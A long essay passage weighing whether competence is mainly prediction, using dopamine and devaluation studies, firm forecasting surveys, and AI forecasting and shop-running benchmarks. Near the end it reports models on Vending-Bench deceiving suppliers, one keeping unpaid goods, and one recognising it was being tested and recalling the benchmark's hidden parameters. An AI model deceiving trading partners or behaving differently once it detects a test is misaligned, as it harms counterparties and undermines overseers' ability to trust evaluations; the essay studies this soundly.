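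They also ask why a prediction should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who predicts drinking but isn't drinking can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, which is often easier. The theory therefore needs some predictions that resist evidence, yet people on hunger strikes or religious fasts seem able to give up their predictions of eating or drinking.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer in *Controlled Optimism* that precision, the confidence the brain places in a prediction, determines which predictions drive action. On their account, the brain holds some optimistic predictions, such as adequate blood sugar, with great confidence even during a famine, and that confidence drives the search for food. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than bodily ones. They see no essential difference between a goal and a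 prediction. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics finds that she isn't, something like a goal becomes something like a belief.

But what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. Sun and Firestone point out in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, that an optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist predicts a feast with friends. They add a case that seems even harder to explain, in which someone going out for the evening predicts drinking too much, and so takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions made themselves come true, this one should lead to more drinking.

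A defender can handle this case with the formula for G. Heavy drinking is among the observations the agent expects, and sobriety is among its preferences, p̃, so the agent looks for a policy that brings the two closer together. This works only because the formula separates forecasts from preferences, as we ordinarily separate beliefs from desires. An agent could therefore forecast perfectly and still have goals that lead it to sit in the dark.

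Optimism is a further problem for the prediction thesis. An animal that confidently expects food during a famine is making a bad forecast unless it manages to make the forecast true. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that accuracy and optimism may trade off. They cite evidence that depressed people are more realistic and less motivated, though a larger study by Amelia Dev and colleagues in 2022 failed to reproduce the extra realism. If this trade-off exists, the theory implies that an agent needs some inaccurate predictions in order to act.

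Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely instead on the epistemic term. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period should explore now, even if exploring is surprising in the short run. The second animal in the table leaves the room for this reason alone. But once it knows which box holds the food, opening that box has the same G as staying (0.69), so it has no reason to go out again. Sun and Firestone similarly point out that people replay songs they know by heart, and that terminally ill people take trips that will never improve their predictions.

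Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They describe the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, rather than as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it means the framework's success is not evidence that competence consists of forecasting, since the framework could describe an incompetent agent just as well.

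### Errors in predicted reward

Experiments can separate what the theory merges. Work on dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, provides the best-known evidence that brains learn from prediction errors. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys matches a quantity from reinforcement learning,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

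where r is the reward, V(s) is the value the animal had predicted, V(s′) is the value it predicts now and γ is the discount factor. At first, the cells fire when a monkey receives a drop of juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light precedes the juice, they fire at the light and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their activity drops below its normal level at the moment it was due. With juice worth 1 and almost no discounting, δ is 1 for unexpected juice, 0 for expected juice and −1 for missing juice.

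Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that this signal can cause learning. They taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then added a light to the sound. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar. When the researchers artificially activated dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, as if the sugar were a surprise, the rats learned about the light too.

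These results support the idea that animals become competent partly by predicting. But the animals here predict value, and a value can be right without containing any information about what will happen. A rat that has learned only that a lever is good does not know whether the lever brings sugar or water. Dopamine cells probably track more than value. In 2017, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that the cells also responded when rats received a different flavour of milk from the one they expected, though the rats liked both equally. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard reading in 2022, arguing that dopamine release in mice fits a signal for learning the causes of rewards better than it fits δ.

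Dopamine also affects how hard an animal will work, which is separate from what it has learned to expect. In a 1991 experiment by John Salamone and colleagues, rats could press a lever for a food they preferred or eat ordinary chow lying in the cage. Healthy rats mostly pressed the lever. After the researchers depleted dopamine in one part of the brain, the rats pressed much less and ate more of the chow. They still had an appetite but put less effort into getting the better food.

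### When the reward loses its value

Outcome devaluation experiments test whether an animal acts because it foresees a particular result. In a classic 1981 version, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring a press. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods. Finally, they returned the lever but supplied no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about the results of pressing.

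Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. To do so, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. An agent with only a stored value for pressing would have kept pressing as before, because nothing had changed that value.

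With enough practice, animals can stop using this foresight. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses responded to the devaluation, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing. Their pressing had become a habit, an action that a situation triggers regardless of what its result is currently worth. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily switched off a small area at the front of the brain in rats with long training, and the rats responded to devaluation again. An animal can therefore still know that the food has lost its value while acting out of habit.

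Habits let an animal act faster, because it doesn't have to foresee the result of every movement. A trained rat can act well without looking ahead as long as its circumstances stay the same, much as MuZero kept most of its performance when it stopped searching. The evidence that training produces habits in people is weaker. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments that tried to create habits in volunteers with more training, and all five failed.

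### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a game that can detect foresight in people from one choice to the next. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the player picks one, which pays either a small sum or nothing. The chances of payment drift slowly, so players have to keep learning.

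The informative turns are those with a rare transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins. A model-free player, who only strengthens choices that came before a reward, will choose A again. A player who uses a world model will switch to B, because the blue screen is now worth reaching and B leads there more often.

| What happened on the last turn | Model-free player | Model-based player |
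|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats |

The 17 volunteers used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. They repeated rewarded choices more than a purely model-based player would, but the kind of transition also affected their choices, which it wouldn't for a purely model-free player. On a scale from 0 for wholly model-free to 1 for wholly model-based, the typical volunteer scored about 0.4. In brain scans, error signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, also reflected both kinds of value, although many researchers had expected them to be purely model-free.

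The original game was a poor test of whether foresight increases earnings. Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman showed in 2016 that players who planned more earned no more, partly because the chances of payment changed too little for planning to help. When they redesigned the game so that planning was worth the effort, people planned more, and those who planned more earned more. This gives some support to the variation version, but the experimenters had listed the game's two options, and earnings depended on little except foresight.

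The finding that people mix the two methods is also disputed. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave players clearer instructions in the form of a story, and the players' choices became almost entirely model-based. The researchers suggest that many players in earlier studies were planning with a mistaken idea of how the game worked, which can look like a partly model-free strategy. If so, some apparent failures to use foresight came from false beliefs, as with many of GPT-6.1's errors.

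### People who know and choose badly

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes, seem to be the clearest case of prediction without competence. The best-known patient, whom researchers call EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from this region. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests afterwards. But he lost his job, put his savings into a venture that failed and went bankrupt, and could spend hours deciding where to eat.

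In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave EVR tests that roughly correspond to the four parts of an agent described earlier. They asked him to think of possible responses to awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions and plan steps towards a goal. He did as well as healthy people or better. His ability to come up with options and predict their consequences therefore seemed intact, at least in these tests, and his difficulty seemed to lie in choosing.

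Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then developed a card game to study the problem in the laboratory. A player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but contain such large fines that the player loses a net $250 for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but yield a net gain of $250 for every ten. Healthy players gradually move to the second pair, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with the first. In a 1997 study, three of six patients correctly identified the bad decks but kept choosing from them. Damasio proposes that the damage cuts off bodily feelings that normally mark an option as bad, so knowing that a deck is bad no longer influences the patient's choices.

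This evidence calls for caution, partly because three patients are very few. The claim about feelings also relied partly on the finding that healthy players choose well before they can explain why. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, healthy players who chose well usually did know which decks were better.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah raised a more serious doubt in 2005. In the standard game, the bad decks start with a run of large wins, so every player first learns to prefer them and later has to unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the fines came early, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy people. The damage may therefore impair the ability to update learned values, which are a kind of prediction. That would make the patients worse predictors in one respect, but it does not explain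 why the three who could describe the bad decks failed to act on the description.

EVR's test results are also weaker evidence than they look. In the tests, he described what could happen in imaginary situations, mostly to other people. Nobody recorded how likely he thought each outcome was or checked his forecasts about his own investments. He may have known what can go wrong in business and still have been far too confident about his own venture.

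A devaluation test avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on what patients say or on unlearning a run of early wins. In 2017, Justin Reber and colleagues gave one to patients with ventromedial damage. The patients learned which actions earned which foods, then ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. People without this damage turned away from the action that earned that food, but the patients kept choosing it. Like language models that reason correctly and then act otherwise, the patients had the relevant facts but did not act on them. An agent also has to connect an action's expected result with what that result is worth at the moment of choice.

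## Evidence from firms and managers

Economists who separate prediction from judgement have studied how improving one affects the value of the other. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) defines judgement as the process of determining payoffs. In its model, a manager chooses between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on circumstances. The manager does not know these payoffs at first and must put effort into working them out.

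Suppose a bank's software correctly estimates that a card payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If a fraud costs the bank $500 and refusing an honest customer costs it $5, approving the payment costs $10 on average and refusing it costs $4.90, so the bank should refuse. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 instead, refusing the payment costs $19.60 on average, so the bank should approve it even though the forecast is the same.

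According to Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to launch a product, and demand is equally likely to be high or low. At each level of demand, launching would either gain 10 or lose 14, with equal and independent odds, and staying out would gain nothing. If the manager hasn't worked out which payoff applies, launching loses 2 on average, so it is better to stay out even with a perfect demand forecast. Working out the payoffs at both levels of demand raises the average gain from zero to 2.5 without a forecast and to 5 with one.

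| Average profit | Without judgement | With judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Without a forecast | 0 | 2.5 |
| With a perfect forecast | 0 | 5 |

Without judgement, the launch loses 2 on average whether demand is high or low, so a forecast of demand is useless. With judgement alone, the manager launches only if the launch would be profitable at both levels of demand, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding a forecast doubles the value of judgement, because the launch then needs to be profitable only at the forecast level, which happens half the time.

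But in a later version of their paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers it for others. A predictor can also learn judgement by copying people. Digitopoly's example is the self-driving car, which became practical to develop once engineers had software predict what a human driver would do. A driver's choices already reflect how bad a collision or a delay is, so a system that predicts those choices well doesn't have to work this out.

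Some of what economists call judgement is also prediction in the sense used here. The cost of offending a bank customer depends largely on whether the customer will leave, which the bank has to predict. But a forecast can't settle how much the bank should care about its profits compared with, say, its customers' convenience. The economists' distinction between prediction and judgement is therefore a weaker objection to the prediction thesis than it first appears, because much of working out payoffs is prediction.

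### Well-run firms and their forecasts

Forecasting is easier to measure across thousands of firms than judgement. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) uses two surveys by the UK's Office for National Statistics, one from 2017, a year after the Brexit vote, and one from late 2020, during the Covid pandemic. The surveys covered more than 20,000 firms with at least ten employees. Managers answered 12 questions about how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff, which gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1. They also forecast their firm's sales and the growth of the British economy, and gave probabilities for different outcomes.

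The average error in forecasts of sales growth was 17.4 percentage points. Firms at the 90th percentile for management quality had errors 3.5 points smaller than firms at the 10th percentile, a difference equal to 20% of the average error. For GDP forecasts the difference was only 0.28 points, or 4.7% of the average error, but the pandemic had made large errors almost unavoidable. In an earlier version that used only the 2017 survey, Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2021) found a difference of 13%. They suggest that well-managed firms may simply pay more attention to published forecasts.

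The better-managed firms also seemed to know that their forecasts were better. The spread of outcomes they considered possible for their own sales was about 26% narrower. After the researchers controlled for factors such as size, age, industry and managers' education, that gap shrank to about 6%, and the gap for GDP forecasts was no longer statistically significant.

Firms that forecast more accurately also did better in later years. Among similar firms, those with a sales forecast error 10 points larger had, on average, about 1 point less growth in employment by 2022, 4.7 points less growth in profit per worker and a 0.3-point lower chance of survival. These differences are statistically significant, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, sales forecast errors account for only about 0.1% of the variation between firms in each outcome.

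Even these links may not exist because good forecasts lead to good decisions. Bloom and colleagues write that they cannot separate cause and effect. Several other explanations are plausible:

- A firm that loses its main customer will miss its sales forecast and may also close, however good its forecasting was.
- A firm in a steady business will find its sales easier to predict and may also be more likely to survive.
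- Successful firms can afford forecasters. In a 2025 survey by the Atlanta Federal Reserve, 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten.
- A sales forecast is often also a target. A firm that is good at carrying out its plans will tend to hit its forecast, so part of what looks like foresight may be execution.

### A forecast that no firm can influence

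Forecasts of GDP avoid some of these problems, because the outcome is the same for every firm and no single firm can do much to change it. In *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy*, Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2018) used 25 years of forecasts from about 1,000 firms listed on Japanese stock exchanges, collected in an annual survey. They compared each firm with itself in other years and removed anything that affected all firms in the same year.

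When a firm's forecast for GDP growth was one percentage point higher, its investment grew 2.5 points faster the next year and its employment 0.2 points faster, so the forecasts firms gave in the questionnaire probably reflected their real expectations. When the forecast was wrong by one point, profit was about 8% lower and productivity 0.54% lower. Profit was lower whether the firm had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, but only excessive optimism clearly reduced productivity, perhaps because the firm had hired people and bought machines that it couldn't fully use.

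Tanaka and colleagues checked whether good managers might produce both good forecasts and good profits. If so, a firm's average error over the previous five years should predict profit, since it measures the managers' ability better than a single year's error does. But only the latest error predicted profit. Next year's forecast error did not predict this year's profit either, which makes it less likely that bad results cause bad forecasts.

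This is the best evidence from firms that forecasts affect results, but it bears less on the variation version than it seems to. The study compares each firm with itself, which removes all the lasting differences between firms that the variation version is meant to explain. It shows that a firm does better in years when it foresees the economy correctly, but not that the most successful firms are the ones that usually foresee it correctly.

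The size of the effect is also surprising. In the simplest model that Tanaka and colleagues use, a firm hires and invests according to the demand it expects and cannot adjust afterwards. Let z be the strength of demand the firm expects divided by its actual strength. The model implies that the firm earns the following share of the profit it could have made with a perfect forecast:

σz^(σ−1) − (σ−1)z^σ,

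where σ measures how readily customers switch to other products. If σ is 4, a firm that overestimates demand by 1% loses 0.06% of its profit. A firm that overestimates it by 10% loses 7%, and by 20%, 31%. Small errors cost almost nothing because a firm near its best size gains about as much from extra sales as it pays for the extra workers and machines.

In this model, a one-point error in forecasting GDP could cost a firm 8% of its profit only if it led the firm to misjudge its own demand by about 11%. Real profit margins are often thinner than the model's, which would magnify the loss. Still, some of the 8% probably has another cause, such as a crisis that distracts managers from both forecasting and running the firm.

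### What managers' biases cost

Two studies have estimated how much more firms would be worth if their managers made the best use of their information. Economists call this standard rational expectations. A manager who meets it still gets surprises, but knows how likely they are.

Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, studied a monthly survey of American executives, most of them chief financial officers. Their forecasts of sales growth were not too optimistic on average, but they were far too confident in them. The probabilities they stated implied an average error of about 4 percentage points, while the actual average was about 18. They also expected current conditions to last longer than they did. For each extra percentage point of current growth, they overestimated the following year's growth by another 0.2 points.

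Barrero then built a model of firms that hire and fire workers as business conditions change, and fitted it to the survey. The managers in the model expect a good or bad spell to last, so they change their workforce too much and later have to reverse the change, which is expensive. Replacing such a manager with one who has rational expectations raises the value of a typical firm by 2.1%.

The loss was smaller among Italian firms. Ma, Ropele and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, matched about 37,000 yearly sales forecasts to company accounts. Firms that were too pessimistic one year tended to be too pessimistic the next, which suggests that managers reacted too little to news, the opposite of Barrero's finding. In their model, the typical manager invests 10% too little after moderately good news about productivity and 17% too much after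 moderately bad news, but correcting the bias would raise the firm's value by only 0.65%.

Ma and colleagues explain the difference with the same logic as the profit formula above. A firm that invests somewhat too much or too little still earns close to the maximum profit, because profit changes little near its peak. This counts against the idea that competence depends mainly on predicting a little better than one's rivals. Many management decisions, such as how many people to hire, are matters of degree, and an approximate forecast is good enough for them.

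But both estimates leave out much of what better prediction could offer. They exclude the value of gathering better information. They also assume that the firm already knows its options and always picks the one it believes is best, so they cannot show how much it would gain by thinking of a new product or acting more consistently on its beliefs. And the curve is flat only near the top, so a founder who expects ten times as many customers as exist can still lose everything.

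### Trying to improve forecasts

An experiment on the variation version must first improve the forecasts of randomly chosen firms, which has proved difficult. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) asked 6,594 American firms, mostly very small, to forecast their next three months of revenue through an online payments company. Owners earned a reward for forecasts within 10% of actual revenue, but only 18% of forecasts were that accurate. On average, forecasts were 16% too high. When owners gave a range, actual revenue fell outside it 39% of the time.

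Among firms that made at least eight forecasts, lasting differences between firms accounted for 30% of the variation in these errors, so the errors were not all bad luck. Some owners were usually too optimistic and others usually too pessimistic. Differences this large in how owners forecast could in principle explain some of the differences in their success.

The researchers then tried four ways of improving the forecasts in randomised trials. Showing owners their recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about 2 percentage points, and each extra $100 of reward raised it by 0.9 points. Having owners practise on imaginary businesses had no measurable effect. Neither did asking them to think through different scenarios first, as successful forecasters in tournaments tend to do. None of the improvements lasted until the next survey. Because the forecasts barely changed, we can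 learn little from these trials about whether better forecasts would make firms more successful.

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues had more success with a different kind of training. In a trial they published in 2020, 116 Italian start-ups attended ten sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The researchers taught half of them to work like scientists, by setting out a theory of why the idea should succeed, deriving predictions from it and testing them rigorously. The other half learned the same tools but applied them by intuition.

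For example, a founder who wants to sell meal kits to students might predict that most students cook at least three times a week and would pay €6 for a kit. The founder would decide in advance how many students must confirm this, interview a fair sample, and change the plan if too few do. Without such a rule, the founder could easily ask a few friends and mistake their polite interest for demand.

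Over about a year, the founders with the scientific training earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a substantially different idea, but no more likely to give up. Most of the start-ups had no revenue yet, so a few successes had a large effect on the average. In 2024, Camuffo and colleagues analysed four trials covering 759 firms. But in this larger sample, founders with the scientific training were more likely to abandon their projects. They also tended to change direction once or twice, rather than never or repeatedly. They earned more on average, although revenue again varied enormously between firms.

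Better forecasts are one possible reason. A founder who tests an idea properly gets a more accurate estimate of its prospects, and can drop it before spending more money. Camuffo and colleagues interpreted their first results this way, suggesting that the training makes founders less likely to pursue a bad idea that looks good or to reject a good idea that looks bad.

But the main results do not include any score for the founders' forecasts, such as a Brier score, so we cannot tell whether accuracy improved or how much any improvement contributed to the extra revenue. The training may also have helped in other ways. A founder who has to explain why customers would buy a product may think of a better product, which improves the founder's options. Setting a pass mark in advance makes it harder to ignore a bad result, which could narrow the gap between belief and action without changing what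 the founder believes.

The trials still support part of the prediction thesis. The founders did better after learning to make explicit predictions about their plans and check them, and because they were randomly assigned to the training, it probably caused the improvement. The training for American owners may have failed because they practised estimating revenue they would have earned anyway, whereas the founders made predictions that could change what they did next.

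### The test scores of Swedish leaders

If leading organisations well depended mainly on intellectual ability, we might expect leaders to have exceptional test scores. Sweden has unusually good data on this because for decades nearly all young men took the army's tests at about 18. In a 2017 study of who becomes a politician, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues linked the results to later careers. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Barak and Edelman, reproduces some of the study's figures.

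| Occupation | Average score above the mean, in standard deviations | Average earnings per year, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with at least 250 employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large firms scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 80% of the population. Doctors scored 1.2 above the mean, higher than about 88%, but earned a third as much as the heads of large firms. Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that intellectual ability matters less in jobs that require long-term strategy.

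The army tested recruits' logical reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, but not their forecasting. Intelligence helps with forecasting, but the link is modest. In a large forecasting tournament, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between a reasoning test and accuracy. A chief executive's forecasts about an industry also depend on decades of experience gained after the army test.

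The averages also reflect who gets a job rather than who does it well. Medical schools select students largely by grades, so doctors would have high scores even if a lower-scoring person could do the work equally well. Voters and company boards look for other qualities, such as the ability to persuade. Renée Adams and colleagues found in 2018 that the typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. To learn whether more intelligent chief executives do the job better, we would have to compare chief executives with one another.

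The Swedish data therefore count against the idea that firms and voters choose the most intelligent people as leaders. They provide very little evidence about whether successful leaders are unusually good at predicting the results of their decisions.

### How much prediction could explain

The UK data allow a rough comparison between forecasting and other parts of management. Firms with smaller sales forecast errors tended to be more productive, but these errors account for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The management score, which covers monitoring, targets and incentives, accounts for about 2%. Both figures are low partly because surveys measure forecasting and management crudely. Still, firms at the 90th percentile of the management score had 44% more value added per worker than firms at the 10th percentile of similar size, age, industry and capital.

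One forecast is a poor measure of a manager's foresight, because even the best forecaster can be unlucky. If only 30% of the variation in errors reflects lasting differences, as it does among the American firms with many forecasts, forecasting ability would account for about 3% of the variation in productivity rather than 1%. Even 3% may be too high, because part of the correlation probably comes from productivity improving forecasts, or from good execution improving both.

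Experiments show that factors other than prediction can have large effects. In 2000, the economist Edward Lazear reported that output per worker rose by 44% at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, when it started paying its fitters for each windscreen instead of by the hour. About half of the gain came from the same people doing more work, which better forecasts seem unlikely to explain. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom and other economists reported that free advice from consultants had raised productivity in Indian textile plants by 17% within a year. The consultants mostly introduced routines for maintaining machines, tracking defects and controlling stock. Some of these routines help managers to foresee trouble, but much of the benefit came from doing routine tasks reliably.

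Luck also matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues estimate that bias raises the variance of Italian managers' sales forecast errors by 15%. If the managers used their information perfectly, about 87% of the variance would remain. Better information might remove some of it, but the rest comes from events the managers could not have foreseen.

Poor forecasters can also have compensating strengths. Ma and colleagues cite a 2012 study by David Hirshleifer and others, which found that overconfident managers invested more in innovation and got more out of each unit of research spending. Barrero notes that research has found resoluteness and the ability to execute plans valuable in chief executives, and that both may accompany overconfidence.

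Defenders of the prediction thesis can best reply that these surveys measure the wrong forecasts. Managers predicted their sales and the state of the economy, but strategic competence depends on foreseeing what would follow from each possible decision. Most of a chief executive's effect on a firm may come from two or three decisions in a decade, such as whether to enter a new market, and no survey has scored forecasts of what would follow from each option. The start-up trials come closest to testing this skill, and they found larger benefits than the surveys suggest.

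If that reply is right, prediction could matter much more in new ventures and major strategic decisions than in the daily running of a firm. But for established firms, the measured part of forecasting probably explains a few per cent of the differences in performance at most, whereas the variation version is true only if forecasting explains most of them. To support that version, researchers would have to show that managers' untested forecasts about their own major decisions differ far more in quality, and matter far more, than the forecasts that have been scored.

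## AI systems that forecast well and what they achieve

AI systems are useful for testing the prediction thesis because many have scored forecasting records, which few managers have, and researchers can put them in charge of a business. If the thesis is right, a system that forecasts as well as the best people should need little else to run a small shop about as well as a capable person. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly matched the best people, so we can check whether AI systems can also run a shop that well.

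### Level with the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in large forecasting tournaments. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about how a published series, such as a share price, will move. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability.

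The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

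The superforecasters in this comparison answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would have done on the questions AI systems have answered since. The claim of parity rests on that estimate until results are out from a new human round, which the institute announced for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. However, the benchmark uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than the forecast of a typical member of the group.

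ForecastBench also shows entrants the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the price entrants saw. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Even against the older price, which is an easier standard, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it would have.

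Simple models that lack the top entrants' tools depend almost entirely on the price. Without it, their Brier score is about 0.24 (converted from Dominus's figures), barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With it, they score about 0.10, still worse than the 0.085 from copying the price.

A system's score on market questions may overstate how well it can predict the results of its own decisions, because an agent usually can't look up a market price for its own options. For example, no market quotes the chance that one shop's new snack will sell at $3.

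The forecasting website Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. In each tournament, a team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professionals on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where 0 means a draw. The last gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the professionals typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 1.22 times as high as the bots did. At −0.26, the ratio is 1.003.

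Individual professionals still have a slight edge over bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots also do well in open competition. One came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Another was leading the summer cup on 20 August, when de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reversed a year-old judgement that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores also support the new judgement.

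### Picking ventures that will raise money

Forecasts about new products are closer to what a business strategist needs. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested models on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model was given anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It made 870 comparisons, covering all 435 possible pairs in both orders, and the projects were then ranked by their number of wins.

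The researchers then compared each ranking with the money the projects raised, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the pooled choices of 346 managers scored 0.19. Gemini's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), although Csaszar and colleagues say the top models outperformed the humans.

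A more accurate ranking did not always lead to better investments. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926 each, and judging by the published averages, five of them raised about 88% of the money. The managers' five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised only 50% as much, even though that investor had ranked the whole list more accurately. The managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects, where errors had little effect on the total raised. However, the largest project raised about 41% of the top five's total, so this result depends heavily on who happened to include it.

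The tournament is good evidence that language models can judge business ideas from a description. It tested nothing else, since other people had thought of the projects and the evaluators' choices did not affect how much a project raised. Trading is similar because the options are to buy, sell or wait, and an accurate forecast leads almost directly to profit. Founders of AI forecasting companies have reported large trading gains, according to Astral Codex Ten. If their accounts are accurate, good prediction may be nearly enough to succeed when someone else has supplied a short list of options.

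### Running a shop

In Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs, a language model has to run a vending machine, which means finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task is easy, but there are many of them. Petersson (2025) found that two of the early models made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. A model that forgets an order will later be wrong about its stock, but the main problem is poor memory rather than poor foresight.

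Newer models earn far more. In the second version, which adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* uses that estimate for comparison, but no one has achieved it, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

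Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, even though it is one of the most capable models on general benchmarks. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model recognised that it was being tested and recalled from the published paper that each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. Despite having this information, it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and questioned whether its trading partners were real. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or go bust. We can't tell whether it ordered so little because it expected trouble, which would be a problem of prediction, or because it held back money from plans it expected to succeed.

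Profit in this simulation also depends on what a model is willing to do. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which made $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for. An honest model with equally good forecasts would earn less, so part of the difference in profit between models may come from their goals.

Real shops have been harder for models to run. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money in its first month. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that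 it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. A better forecast would not have helped with the discounts, because the model had already accepted the argument against them.

The shop mostly made a profit in a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Anthropic largely credited procedures, such as having the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Those checks improved the model's predictions and also stopped it from agreeing to whatever a customer asked, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

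### Inventing a business

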